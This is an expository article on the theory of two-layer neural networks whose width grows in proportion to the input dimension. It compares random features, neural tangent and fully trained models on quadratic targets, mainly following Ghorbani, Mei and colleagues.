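# High-dimensional analysis of two-layer neural networks whose width grows in proportion to the input dimension

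## Two-layer networks, test error and the proportional limit

A two-layer neural network takes a list of d numbers, computes N weighted sums of them, one per neuron, passes each sum through the same nonlinear function and adds up the results. With enough neurons it can approximate almost any function. High-dimensional analysis, a branch of learning theory that borrows from statistics, random matrix theory and statistical physics, lets d and N grow to infinity together at a fixed ratio and computes how well the trained network predicts. Much of learning theory gives upper bounds on a network's error, which can be far above the true value. High-dimensional analysis gives a curve for the error itself, which can be checked against simulations.

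In *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) at Stanford trained the same network in three different ways on a quadratic function. They found large gaps between the results whenever the network's width N was smaller than the input dimension d. Much of the work below grew out of this comparison.

### The network and its error

The network computes

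f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to N.

Here x is the input, wᵢ is neuron i's vector of d first-layer weights, σ is the activation function (for instance the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and aᵢ is the neuron's second-layer weight. Many papers add a constant, or divide the sum by N or √N. The divisor doesn't change which functions the network can represent, but it greatly affects how the network trains.

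The training error is the average squared difference between f(x) and y over the n training examples (x, y). The test error is the expected squared difference between f(x) and the true function f*(x) on a fresh input. Dividing the test error by the variance of f* makes it comparable across problems, with a value of 1 for always predicting the mean of f* and 0 for perfect prediction.

In the teacher–student set-up, the theorist chooses a second network, the target or teacher, and uses it to label the data, sometimes with added noise. The trained network is the student. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, trace this practice to work by physicists in 1989 and 1990. The theorist knows both the teacher and the probability distribution from which it was drawn. Knowing the distribution makes it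 possible to compute the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest average test error that any method could reach, and so to distinguish error the student could have avoided from error caused by a lack of information in the data.

In the standard version, the inputs have independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target's weights are also random. Real data are very different, but Gaussian inputs simplify the calculation. If x is Gaussian, then w·x and u·x are jointly Gaussian for any two weight vectors w and u, and their covariance is the inner product w·u, usually called the overlap. Averaging a function of w·x and u·x over the d-dimensional input therefore reduces to averaging over two numbers. The test error depends on the weights only through the second-layer weights, the lengths of the first-layer vectors and their overlaps.

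### Hermite coefficients

How it depends on the overlaps is a matter of the activation function, and the bookkeeping runs through the Hermite polynomials: He₀(z) = 1, He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, and so on. For a standard Gaussian z these are uncorrelated with one another, so they act as perpendicular axes for functions of z. The k-th Hermite coefficient of σ is

μₖ = E[σ(z) Heₖ(z)],

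and the activation is the sum of the pieces (μₖ/k!) Heₖ(z). The average of σ(z)² is the sum of μₖ²/k!. (Authors who rescale the polynomials to unit variance report μₖ/√k! instead, a common source of confusion when comparing formulas.)

The activation σ(z) = z² − 1 is He₂ itself, so μ₂ = E[(z² − 1)²] = 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 and every other coefficient is zero. The ReLU has infinitely many nonzero coefficients. Its first three are μ₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, μ₁ = E[z² 1(z > 0)] = 1/2 and μ₂ = 1/√(2π), and the table in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) gives μ₃ = 0 and μ₄ = −1/√(2π). The output of a ReLU neuron has a variance of about 0.341. The linear term contributes 0.25, or 73% of the variance, the quadratic term 23%, and all terms of degree three and above the remaining 3%. For odd activations such as tanh, all even coefficients are zero, including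 μ₂.

For weight vectors of length one, the coefficients and the overlaps combine in a single formula:

E[σ(w·x) σ(u·x)] = Σₖ (μₖ²/k!) (w·u)ᵏ.

Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, use the same expansion to split a network's test error into one contribution per degree. The degree-k term depends on the kth power of the overlap between student and target directions. Two random directions in d dimensions have an overlap of about 1/√d, so this term starts at about d^(−k/2). A student that begins at random therefore gets a usable signal from the linear part of the target, a weaker one from the quadratic part, and almost none from the cubic part until some of its neurons point in roughly the right direction.

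### Why let the dimension go to infinity

A network trained on random data from a random starting point has a random test error, but much of that randomness averages out in high dimension. For example, the squared length of a vector with d independent Gaussian entries of mean 0 and variance 1/d is 1 on average, with a standard deviation of √(2/d), which is 0.45 at d = 10 and 0.045 at d = 1,000. Similarly, in the limit that Maillard and colleagues study, the test error for one draw of target and data converges to the average over all draws, so it is enough to compute that average rather than a full distribution.

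Taking a limit also gives an exact location to the boundary between two kinds of behaviour, which a finite network crosses gradually. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, compare this to physics, where a model of a magnet has a true phase transition only when the number of particles is infinite.

The limiting behavior depends on how the width N grows with the input dimension d, which a simple example without training can illustrate. Let G be the N by N matrix of overlaps wᵢ·wⱼ between N weight vectors in d dimensions, with all vector entries independent Gaussians of variance 1/d. The diagonal entries of G are squared lengths, close to 1, and the others are close to 0, of size 1/√d. Each entry of G therefore converges to the corresponding entry of the identity matrix as d grows. Couillet and Liao show in *Random Matrix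 Methods for Machine Learning* that even the largest deviation among all the entries vanishes, provided N grows no faster than some power of d.

The eigenvalues need not tend to 1, even though the error in each entry vanishes. If N stays fixed, there are only finitely many of these errors, so every eigenvalue does tend to 1. Suppose instead that N/d tends to a ratio ρ. There are about N² off-diagonal entries, each with an average square of 1/d, so their squares sum to about N²/d = ρN. Up to negligible terms, this is also the sum of the squared distances of the N eigenvalues from 1. The average squared distance is therefore about ρ, which does not shrink as d grows.

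Marchenko and Pastur proved in 1967 that the eigenvalues fill the interval from (1 − √ρ)² to (1 + √ρ)² with a non-random density. At ρ = 0.5 the interval runs from 0.086 to 2.91. Liao (2024) notes in the lecture slides *RMT4ML* that the spread is visible even where one would not expect it, with eigenvalues from 0.81 to 1.21 at ρ = 0.01, when there are a hundred dimensions for every neuron. At ρ = 1 the lower edge reaches zero. When ρ > 1, at least N − d eigenvalues are exactly zero, because more than d vectors in d dimensions cannot be linearly independent.

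This spread determines how much the variance of the network's output depends on the vector a of second-layer weights. If σ were linear, that variance would be aᵀGa. At ρ = 0.5, two choices of a with the same length can then give variances that differ by a factor of 34, because some combinations of neurons nearly cancel and others reinforce each other. If σ is nonlinear with μ₀ = 0, the formula for E[σ(w·x) σ(u·x)] replaces G with μ₁²G plus terms built from higher powers of the overlaps. Those powers are so small off the diagonal that the added terms amount to a multiple of the identity, apart from one outlying eigenvalue contributed by degree two. The nonlinear part of σ therefore looks like independent noise added to each neuron.

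### Random features and the neural tangent model

Training all the weights is a hard problem to analyse because f is not linear in the wᵢ. Two simplified models avoid the difficulty by leaving the first layer at its random starting values. The random features (RF) model trains only the second layer:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with the wᵢ random and frozen.

The neural tangent (NT) model comes from a Taylor expansion. Write θ for all the weights together and θ₀ for their starting values. For a small change β, the output is approximately f(x; θ₀) + β·∇f(x; θ₀), and for many random starting points the first term is close to zero because the neurons' contributions cancel. Moving wᵢ a little in the direction vᵢ changes neuron i in proportion to σ′(wᵢ·x)(vᵢ·x), where σ′ is the derivative of σ. Ghorbani and colleagues accordingly define the model as

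f(x) = c + Σᵢ (vᵢ·x) σ′(wᵢ·x), with the wᵢ random and frozen and the constant c and the vectors vᵢ trained.

Both models are linear in their trainable parameters, so fitting them is ordinary least squares. RF has N trainable parameters and NT has about N·d. Neither can beat a fully trained network by much. An RF model is a two-layer network with its first layer fixed. An NT neuron is the limit of a scaled difference between two ordinary neurons as their first-layer weights approach each other, so a network with 2N neurons can approximate an NT model with N neurons arbitrarily well.

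Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the term lazy training for the case where gradient descent on a network stays close to gradient descent on its linearisation, the NT model, until training stops. They trace it to the scale of the output. Suppose the network is s·Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), where s depends on N. If all N neurons contribute, changing the output by an amount of order one requires each to move by about 1/(sN). When s = 1/√N, this movement is about 1/√N, which vanishes as N grows, so the linear approximation becomes exact, whereas when s = 1/N, each neuron has to move by an amount of order one and the approximation fails.

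The opposite of lazy training is feature learning, in which the first-layer weights change in a way that depends on the target. Experiments by Chizat and colleagues suggest that feature learning matters in practice. They trained a ReLU network on 100-dimensional inputs labelled by a three-neuron target. The test error rose as they enlarged the random starting weights, which pushes training into the lazy regime, and levelled off at the linearised model's error. Convolutional networks for image recognition also lost accuracy when trained lazily.

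### The competing limits

The oldest way to take the limit holds N fixed while d grows. The physicists Saad and Solla showed in the 1990s that training then reduces to a finite set of differential equations for the overlaps. With three student and three target neurons, there are fifteen overlaps to follow. The equations capture feature learning in full, including the point at which individual student neurons align with individual target neurons, and mathematicians have since made much of this analysis rigorous. However, the target depends on only a few directions in the input. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, call such models weakly expressive. The limit also removes the effect of width relative to dimension, because N/d tends to zero.

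One can instead send N to infinity first, with d held fixed. The resulting limit depends on the output scaling. Dividing by √N gives the lazy limit, in which the trained network is a linear method with a fixed kernel (a fixed measure of similarity between inputs). This makes the limit mathematically tractable, but the network does not learn features.

Dividing by N gives the mean-field limit, which describes the network by the distribution νₜ of its neurons' weights at time t. Up to the choice of time scale, νₜ obeys

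∂ₜνₜ = 2∇·(νₜ ∇Ψ(θ; νₜ)),

an equation for a crowd of particles sliding downhill on a landscape Ψ that the crowd itself shapes. One part of Ψ draws a neuron towards weights that correlate with the labels. The other pushes it away from weights whose work the existing neurons already do. Features do move here, and one consequence is that N drops out of the equation, which fits the observation that wide networks of different widths often behave alike. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, proved that over a bounded training time the approximation needs a number of neurons that depends on the smoothness of the problem but not on d, where an earlier theorem had asked for N much larger than d. They also recovered the kernel description as the early phase of the same dynamics. The difficulty lies in using the equation. The distribution νₜ lives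 in a space of d + 1 dimensions, and without some symmetry to exploit nobody can solve it when d is large.

Luo and colleagues classified the training regimes of infinitely wide ReLU networks, including those between and beyond these two cases, by the relative distance the first-layer weights move during training. This distance tends to zero in the lazy regime, stays of order one in the mean-field case and diverges in a regime they call condensed, where the active neurons align with a few directions. They also fitted networks of 1,000 neurons to four data points with one-dimensional inputs. All three networks fit the data, but between the points the lazy scaling gave a jagged curve, the mean-field scaling a smooth one and the condensed regime something close to straight segments.

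The proportional limit, also called the extensive-width regime, sends N and d to infinity together, with N/d tending to a fixed positive ρ. In the eigenvalue example, all the eigenvalues of G tend to 1 if N stays fixed as d grows. If N goes to infinity first, G has d nonzero eigenvalues, all nearly equal to N/d. The nonzero eigenvalues stay spread out only in the proportional limit. A theory must therefore work in this limit to distinguish a network with half as many neurons as inputs from one with twice as many, and it can do so while still including feature learning.

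In the proportional limit, the output scale also no longer determines whether training is lazy. The rule that a factor of 1/√N produces lazy training assumes that d stays fixed. Zhou and colleagues use this factor at fixed N/d, and their student neurons still align with target neurons, though only after a number of training steps that grows as a power of the width.

This is the hardest of the limits to work with. A student and a target with 1,000 neurons each have about 1.5 million overlaps between them, and this number diverges in the limit, so Saad and Solla's finite set of equations no longer applies. Zhou and colleagues instead track the statistical distribution of the overlaps. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, derive equations for a training run that still contain a full weight matrix, and they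 doubt that any finite set of numbers could replace it. Many of the results rest on methods from statistical physics that are usually accurate but are not proofs, and Nguyen and Barbier count only a few rigorous theorems for Bayesian learning at this scaling. Simulations are needed to check whether the limit describes networks of realistic size. The term "proportional regime" can mislead, because Martin and colleagues reserve it for networks of fixed width whose sample size grows in proportion to d.

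### Two scalings for the number of samples

The sample size n must also grow, in proportion to d² by a count of equations and unknowns. A target with N = ρd neurons in d dimensions has Nd = ρd² first-layer weights, and each labelled example supplies one equation. At d = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the target has 50 neurons and 5,000 weights, so 200 examples are too few to determine it, while 5,000 might be enough.

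This gives two regimes. Under linear sample scaling, n/d stays fixed as d grows, so there is enough data to fit the d coefficients of a linear function or the N second-layer weights of a random features model, but far too little to find the target's first layer. Under quadratic sample scaling, α = n/d² stays fixed, so the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights in the target or in an NT model. *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) finds the same divide, with kernel methods already achieving the best possible error when n is proportional to d, and neural networks outperforming them once n reaches the order of d².

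In principle, on the order of d² examples are enough to determine a target with tanh activation, because its parts at every polynomial degree depend on the same weights, though an algorithm may not be able to find the weights from so few examples. With 100 input variables, the target has 5,000 weights, while a general quadratic function has 5,050 second-order coefficients and a general cubic has over 170,000 third-order ones. Learning the cubic part of the target therefore does not, in principle, require on the order of d³ examples. Symmetry can further reduce the number of parameters to recover. A network with activation z² and equal second-layer weights computes the same function after its neurons are rotated into each other, so Martin and colleagues aim to recover only the d by d matrix Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ, since the labels depend on the weights only through this matrix.

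Ghorbani and colleagues let the number of samples n go to infinity before the width N and input dimension d, so they need not choose how n scales with N and d. With unlimited data there is no error from finite sampling, and the test error measures only how well N neurons can represent the target function under each training method.

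## Quadratic targets with a fixed or linearised first layer

Ghorbani and colleagues compare the training methods on targets of the form

f*(x) = b₀ + xᵀBx,

where the inputs x have independent standard Gaussian entries and B is a symmetric d by d matrix. They take the proportional limit with unlimited data.

Rotating x leaves its distribution unchanged, so we can choose axes along the eigenvectors of B. If the eigenvalues are λ₁, …, λ_d and b₀ is chosen so that the target has mean zero, then f*(x) = Σⱼ λⱼ(xⱼ² − 1). Each xⱼ² − 1 has variance 2, so the target has variance 2‖B‖², where ‖B‖² is the sum of the squared entries of B, which equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues. The normalised error is the expected squared error divided by 2‖B‖².

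If the frozen weights are isotropic, meaning Gaussian with covariance I/d, the normalised error of both models depends on B only through

T = Tr(B)²/(d‖B‖²),

the squared mean eigenvalue divided by the mean squared eigenvalue. T lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when all the eigenvalues are the same, in which case f* depends only on the length of x. It equals 0 when positive and negative eigenvalues cancel, and it tends to 0 when a handful of large eigenvalues dominate. T also measures a share. Split B into (Tr(B)/d)·I and a remainder with trace zero. The two pieces are perpendicular as lists of numbers, and the multiple of the identity accounts for a fraction T of ‖B‖².

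Suppose, for example, that the target is a network with activation z² and ρ*d random neurons, so that B = Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ with each uᵢ of length about one. The trace of B is about ρ*d, and ‖B‖² is the sum of (uᵢ·uⱼ)² over all i and j, which is about ρ*d + ρ*²d. This gives T = ρ*/(1 + ρ*), which is 1/3 for a target with half as many neurons as inputs.

### Why a quadratic target

The reason for choosing quadratics comes from a companion paper, *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019), which describes the functions that the RF and NT models can represent when N grows as a power of d. The inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius √d, the frozen weights are uniform on the unit sphere, and the data are again unlimited. Suppose N lies between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ) for a whole number ℓ and some small positive δ. Then the RF model fits only the best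 degree-ℓ polynomial approximation to the target f*, while the NT model fits only the best approximation of degree ℓ + 1. In both cases the error converges to the size of the part of f* above that degree.

When N is of order d, the RF model therefore fits none of the quadratic part of a target on the sphere, and the NT model fits none of the cubic part. The NT model fits linear functions with far fewer than d neurons. It misses quadratics when N is much smaller than d and fits them when N is much larger. At N = ρd its error on quadratics lies between these extremes, and the companion theorem doesn't give the value. Ghorbani and colleagues accordingly call quadratics the most favourable case for the NT model, so if full training beats it even there, the result can't be attributed to an unfairly hard target.

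These limits match a count of parameters. As Misiakiewicz and Montanari note in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), there are about dᵏ/k! independent polynomials of exact degree k. A linear model with p trainable parameters can represent at most p of them, where p is N for RF and N·d for NT. Plotted against log p/log d, the error of both models falls in steps near whole numbers, and the two curves coincide. Evaluating the NT model takes about p operations, compared with about p·d for an RF model with the same p.

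The same limit applies to sample size. With between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ) samples, no method based on a rotationally invariant kernel can fit more than the degree-ℓ part of the target. This follows directly from the RF theorem, because a kernel method predicts with a sum Σ aᵢh(xᵢ·x/d) over the training inputs xᵢ, which is an RF model whose frozen weights are those inputs. The bound applies to lazily trained, fully connected networks of any depth, since their limiting kernels are rotationally invariant. Such a network needs close to d³ samples before it can do better than a constant on x₁³ − 3x₁, even though this function depends on only one coordinate.

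Ghorbani and colleagues also use a single neuron as a target, f*(x) = σ(w*·x). A network with one neuron represents it exactly, and gradient descent finds w* from about d·log d samples under some conditions on σ. If σ is the ReLU and N is well above d but well below d², the RF model misses the 27% of the variance that isn't linear, and the NT model misses the 3% that comes from terms above degree two. Yehudai and Shamir showed independently in 2019 that neither model can approximate such targets closely unless it has exponentially many neurons or exponentially large coefficients. Their w* depends on the frozen weights, whereas the companion theorem holds for any target fixed in advance.

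Simulations in the companion paper agree with the theory at modest dimensions. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted both models by least squares, using the shifted ReLU max(z − 0.5, 0). The quadratic target was the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half, which has T = 0. For d between 20 and 100, the RF model never beat a constant prediction on this target. The NT model did, and its error appeared to approach zero as the sample grew. On the cubic target Σ(xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ), the NT model failed too. But when the researchers used their knowledge of the target to place the first-layer weights along the coordinate axes, and fitted only the second layer, the error fell well below that of a constant. A network of about this size could therefore represent the cubic, and the NT model failed because its first-layer directions were random.

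They shifted the ReLU because the plain ReLU has μ₃ = 0, and the positive half of the theorem, that a model fits everything up to some degree, requires the corresponding Hermite coefficients to be nonzero. The negative half, that a model fits nothing above that degree, requires much weaker assumptions. For the RF model, it holds for essentially any activation with a finite mean square. For the NT model, the proof also limits the growth of σ′ and requires some high-degree Hermite coefficients to be nonzero, which holds for all common activations except polynomials.

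### Random features on Gaussian inputs

Inputs on the sphere all have the same length, so the part of B proportional to the identity contributes only a constant to f*. Gaussian inputs vary slightly in length, and the RF model can use this variation. The derivation is short for the activation σ(z) = z² − 1 and isotropic weights.

Write φᵢ(x) = (wᵢ·x)² − 1 for the output of neuron i. Let s be the vector with entries sᵢ = E[f*φᵢ], and U the N by N matrix with entries Uᵢⱼ = E[φᵢφⱼ]. Least squares gives the best second-layer weights as a = U⁻¹s, and the remaining error is

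E[f*²] − sᵀU⁻¹s.

For Gaussian x, the covariance of two quadratic forms xᵀAx and xᵀCx is 2Tr(AC), so sᵢ = 2wᵢᵀBwᵢ. The average of sᵢ over the random weights is 2Tr(B)/d, and the deviations from that average are too small to affect the limit, so s is approximately 2Tr(B)/d times the vector of ones.

For U, the diagonal entries are close to 2. The off-diagonal entries are 2(wᵢ·wⱼ)², which average 2/d, plus a small product that comes from the weights not having length exactly one. The off-diagonal entries deviate from 2/d by amounts of order 1/d with random signs, and a random matrix of this kind has eigenvalues of order √N/d, which vanish. The unequal lengths add one outlying eigenvalue, but its eigenvector is almost perpendicular to the vector of ones and so plays no part. What remains is 2I plus a matrix with every entry equal to 2/d. Multiplying the vector of ones by this matrix scales it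 by 2 + 2N/d = 2(1 + ρ). Hence

sᵀU⁻¹s = (2Tr(B)/d)² · N/(2(1 + ρ)) = 2 · (Tr(B)²/d) · ρ/(1 + ρ),

and dividing by the variance 2‖B‖² gives the normalised error

RF error = 1 − T·ρ/(1 + ρ).

The optimal second-layer weights are all nearly equal, so the RF model's output is roughly a multiple of ‖x‖². It can therefore fit the part of B proportional to the identity but none of the trace-zero remainder, and its error stays at or above 1 − T however large ρ becomes. If T = 0, the RF model does no better than a constant at any ρ.

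With the first layer fixed, the model can represent only the quadratic forms Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ. These span at most N of the d(d+1)/2 dimensions of the space of symmetric matrices, or 50 of 5,050 when d = 100 and N = 50. A randomly oriented subspace of this size captures on average about 1% of any given matrix's squared Frobenius norm. In general the fraction is about 2ρ/d, where ρ = N/d, so it vanishes as d grows with ρ fixed.

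This argument does not apply to the identity because every wᵢwᵢᵀ has a positive component along it. The average of wᵢwᵢᵀ over the random weights is I/d, whose squared Frobenius norm is 1/d. Averaging only N of these matrices adds random noise of squared norm about 1/N. The ratio of noise to signal is therefore d/N = 1/ρ, and the best multiple of this average recovers a fraction 1/(1 + 1/ρ) = ρ/(1 + ρ) of the identity part, as in the formula.

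### Other activations and other weights

The RF theorem of Ghorbani and colleagues covers any activation that isn't linear and doesn't grow too fast, a class that includes ReLU, tanh and all polynomials. Take σ to have mean zero, which costs nothing because one can subtract a constant. With isotropic weights the formula becomes

RF error = 1 − T·ψμ₂²/(2 + ψμ₂²),

where ψ is the positive solution of

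ρ/ψ = E[σ(z)²] − μ₁² + μ₁²/(1 + μ₁²ψ).

For σ(z) = z² − 1, μ₁ = 0 and μ₂ = 2, so ψ = ρ/2, which gives the earlier result. For a ReLU with its mean subtracted, ψ is about 4.93 at ρ = 1, and the model recovers 28% of the identity part of B, compared with 50% for z² − 1. The large linear part of a ReLU neuron's output is uncorrelated with a quadratic target, so it only interferes with the fit.

The interference fades as ρ grows, and the error tends to 1 − T. On their conference poster, Ghorbani and colleagues stress that this limit doesn't depend on the nonlinearity. It does require μ₂ to be nonzero. For tanh, μ₂ is zero, so the formula gives an error of 1 at every ρ.

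The choice of random weights matters more than the activation. Suppose the wᵢ have covariance Γ, with Tr(Γ) = 1 so that their typical length is still one. For σ(z) = z² − 1 the error is then

1 − ρd·Tr(BΓ)² / (‖B‖²(1 + ρd‖Γ‖²)).

As ρ goes to infinity this tends to 1 − Tr(BΓ)²/(‖B‖²‖Γ‖²), which is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between B and Γ. It reaches zero only if Γ is proportional to B. When B has no negative eigenvalues, one can set Γ = B/Tr(B). Then Tr(BΓ) = ‖B‖²/Tr(B) and ‖Γ‖² = ‖B‖²/Tr(B)², and the error simplifies to

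RF error with matched weights = T/(T + ρ).

Matched weights help because the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ is a multiple of B. Adding up the neurons with equal second-layer weights therefore reproduces the target plus noise that shrinks as N grows. For the target with T = 1/3, the error at ρ = 1 is 0.25 with matched weights and 0.83 with isotropic ones. At ρ = 10, the errors are 0.03 and 0.70. The theorem assumes that d times the largest eigenvalue of Γ stays bounded, which rules out matched weights for a B dominated by a few eigenvalues.

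The error still vanishes only as ρ goes to infinity, and drawing such weights requires knowing B in advance, which is most of what the network has to learn. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that random features do badly mainly because the representation isn't adapted to the target. Later work at fixed d suggests that training a small part of the layer can give much of the benefit of training all of it. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (He, Lao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the approximation error of networks in which some neurons are trainable and the rest stay random. With d = 5 and random weights drawn at ten times the best-matched scale, training about 4.1% of the neurons lowers this bound by 90% as much as training all of them. The result concerns an upper bound in low dimension, so it doesn't carry over to the exact errors at N = ρd.

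### The neural tangent model

Linearising a network in all its weights gives one set of terms for each layer, so Chizat and colleagues write the kernel of the linearised network as a sum of two kernels. Ghorbani and colleagues keep only the first-layer terms in their NT model. When σ(z) = z², the model can still represent the same functions without the second-layer terms, because aᵢ(wᵢ·x)² is already an NT term with vᵢ = (aᵢ/2)wᵢ. The NT model can therefore never do worse than the RF model with the same frozen weights.

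For this activation σ′(z) = 2z, so the NT model computes

f(x) = c + 2Σᵢ (wᵢ·x)(vᵢ·x) = c + xᵀMx, with M = Σᵢ (wᵢvᵢᵀ + vᵢwᵢᵀ).

The best constant c removes any difference in the means and leaves an expected squared error of 2‖B − M‖². The problem is then to find how closely M can approximate B when the wᵢ are frozen and the vᵢ are free.

If N < d, the weights wᵢ span a random N-dimensional subspace. In orthogonal coordinates whose first N axes span this subspace, the matrix Σ wᵢvᵢᵀ can have any entries in its first N rows and has zeros below. Adding the transpose gives a matrix M that can match B everywhere in the first N rows and columns but is zero in the remaining (d − N) × (d − N) block. The NT model's error is therefore 2‖B₂₂‖², where B₂₂ is that block of B.

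The size of B₂₂ follows from the split of B into its identity part and its trace-zero remainder. The subspace is random, so relative to the new axes the remainder is a randomly rotated matrix, with its squared size spread almost evenly over its d² entries. The block contains a fraction ((d − N)/d)² = (1 − ρ)² of these entries and about the same fraction of the squared size. The identity part looks the same in any axes. All its squared size sits on the diagonal, and the block contains a fraction 1 − ρ of the diagonal. Weighting the two fractions by their shares of ‖B‖²,

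NT error = (1 − ρ)²(1 − T) + (1 − ρ)T = (1 − ρ)² + ρ(1 − ρ)T, for ρ < 1.

If N ≥ d, the weights span the whole space, so no block is left over and the error is exactly zero. This holds at any finite d, with probability one over the random weights.

At ρ = 0.5 and T = 1/3, the NT error is 1/3, half of it from the identity part and half from the remainder. The RF model with the same isotropic weights has an error of 0.89, but at d = 100 it trains only 50 parameters, against 5,000 for NT. Some changes to the vᵢ cancel in M, so the matrices M fill only N·d − N(N − 1)/2 = 3,775 of 5,050 dimensions. This leaves about a quarter of the space uncovered, which is also the NT error when T = 0. For such targets, each model does about as well as a randomly oriented subspace with the same number of dimensions, 3,775 for NT and 50 for RF.

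An RF model with σ(z) = z² − 1 would need 5,050 neurons, each with 100 frozen weights, to fit every quadratic function of 100 inputs exactly. The NT model needs 100 neurons and 10,000 trained weights, nearly half of which are redundant.

When the network is narrow, matched weights can make up for having fewer trained parameters. For small ρ, the RF error with matched weights is about 1 − ρ/T, and the NT error with isotropic weights is about 1 − (2 − T)ρ. Since 1/T exceeds 2 − T whenever T < 1, the RF model has the lower error there, even though it trains d times fewer parameters. For T = 1/3, its error stays lower until ρ reaches about 0.37. The NT error falls to zero at ρ = 1, where the matched RF error is still 0.25.

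The NT theorem is narrower than the RF theorem, covering only σ(z) = z² with isotropic weights. It gives the error averaged over the random weights, although Ghorbani and colleagues note that the error for a single draw is close to this average under a condition on B. The proof relies on σ′ being linear, which makes the whole model one quadratic form. For other activations, the companion theorem gives the NT error on quadratics only when N is much smaller or much larger than d, and the evidence at N = ρd comes from simulations.

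The formula also shows that the NT model can do badly on a simple target. Let B = uuᵀ for a single direction u, so that f* depends only on u·x and a single trained neuron could represent it. Then T = 1/d, which tends to zero, and the NT error is (1 − ρ)². With d/2 neurons, the model still misses a quarter of the target's variance, because it fits u only to the extent that u lies in the span of the random weights.

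## Quadratic targets with all weights trained

Below N = d, the random features and NT models do badly because their first-layer directions are random. Ghorbani and colleagues compared them with a network that learns its directions,

f(x) = c + Σᵢ (wᵢ·x)²,

in which stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example or small batch, adjusts the offset c and every wᵢ. The second-layer weights stay at 1. This costs nothing if they would have been positive anyway, because the length of wᵢ can do the same job. But the quadratic part of f can then never be negative, so the theorem assumes that B has no negative eigenvalues.

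### The best network keeps the largest eigenvalues

Let W be the d by N matrix whose columns are the wᵢ. The quadratic part of the network is xᵀWWᵀx, so training amounts to looking for a matrix WWᵀ close to B. The difference between target and network is a quadratic form in B − WWᵀ plus a constant, and adding its variance to its squared mean gives the loss with unlimited data:

L(W, c) = 2‖B − WWᵀ‖² + (Tr(B − WWᵀ) + b₀ − c)².

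The best offset makes the second term zero and leaves 2‖B − WWᵀ‖². With N neurons, WWᵀ can be any symmetric matrix of rank at most N without negative eigenvalues. A theorem that Eckart and Young proved in 1936 says which matrix of that rank is closest to B: the one that keeps B's N largest eigenvalues, with their eigenvectors, and drops the others. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the eigenvalues of B, the smallest possible error is 2(λ²_{N+1} + … + λ²_d), or after normalising

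full-training error = 1 − (λ₁² + … + λ_N²)/‖B‖².

This result is exact at every finite N and d, whereas the RF formula, and the NT formula for N < d, hold only up to corrections that vanish as d grows. The proportional limit is needed here only to write the sum as a function of ρ.

*On the Impact of Overparameterization* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2023) cites a theorem of Gamarnik and colleagues showing that the loss has the same form for non-Gaussian inputs if their entries are independent and their first four moments match the Gaussian ones. If the fourth moment differs, the loss gains a term that depends on the diagonal of B − WWᵀ.

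For such B and any draw of the frozen weights, the best fully trained network does at least as well as the NT model with the same number of neurons, N, and usually better. Let Q be the projection onto the directions perpendicular to all the frozen weights, so that the NT error is 2‖QBQ‖². A network with WWᵀ = B^½(I − Q)B^½ needs only N neurons, and its error is 2‖B^½QB^½‖². This equals the NT error because both squared norms are Tr(QBQB).

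The fully trained network and the NT model have the same error, 1 − ρ, when B is a multiple of the identity, because every direction then matters equally and choosing directions brings no benefit. Ghorbani and colleagues state in their summary that the gap between the two errors is strictly positive for ρ below 1, but this holds only if the eigenvalues of B are not all equal. The eigenvalues are most spread out for B = uuᵀ, a target that one trained neuron fits perfectly and the NT model fits only partly. In their conference slides, they accordingly describe the gap as arbitrarily large for some B.

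The ranking of the three methods relies on the assumption that B has no negative eigenvalues, or at least that its eigenvalues nearly all share a sign. Suppose instead that half the eigenvalues are 1 and half are −1, and allow second-layer weights of either sign. N fully trained neurons can fit N of the eigenvalues, which leaves an error of 1 − ρ. Since T = 0, the NT error is (1 − ρ)², which is smaller. At ρ = 0.5, the NT error is 0.25 and the fully trained network's is 0.5. An NT model with N neurons can produce a quadratic form of rank 2N, with N positive and N negative eigenvalues, and on a target like this one the extra rank reduces the error more than a good choice of directions does.

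Martin and colleagues studied the same network in 2023 without an offset, so the neurons have to reproduce the target's mean as well as its shape. When the network has fewer neurons than the target, it still learns the largest N eigenvalues, but it inflates each of them by the sum of the dropped eigenvalues divided by N + 2. For eigenvalues drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 1, removing the offset raises the normalised error from 0.033 to 0.057 at ρ = 0.5, and from 0.40 to about 2.6 at ρ = 0.1, which is far worse than a constant prediction.

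### Why gradient descent finds the best network

The formula gives the error of the best network, but training is not guaranteed to find it because L is not convex in W. Earlier results that Ghorbani and colleagues cite rule out bad local minima only for wide networks, for instance those with N at least 2d. Their own argument rules them out at every width, for the loss with unlimited data.

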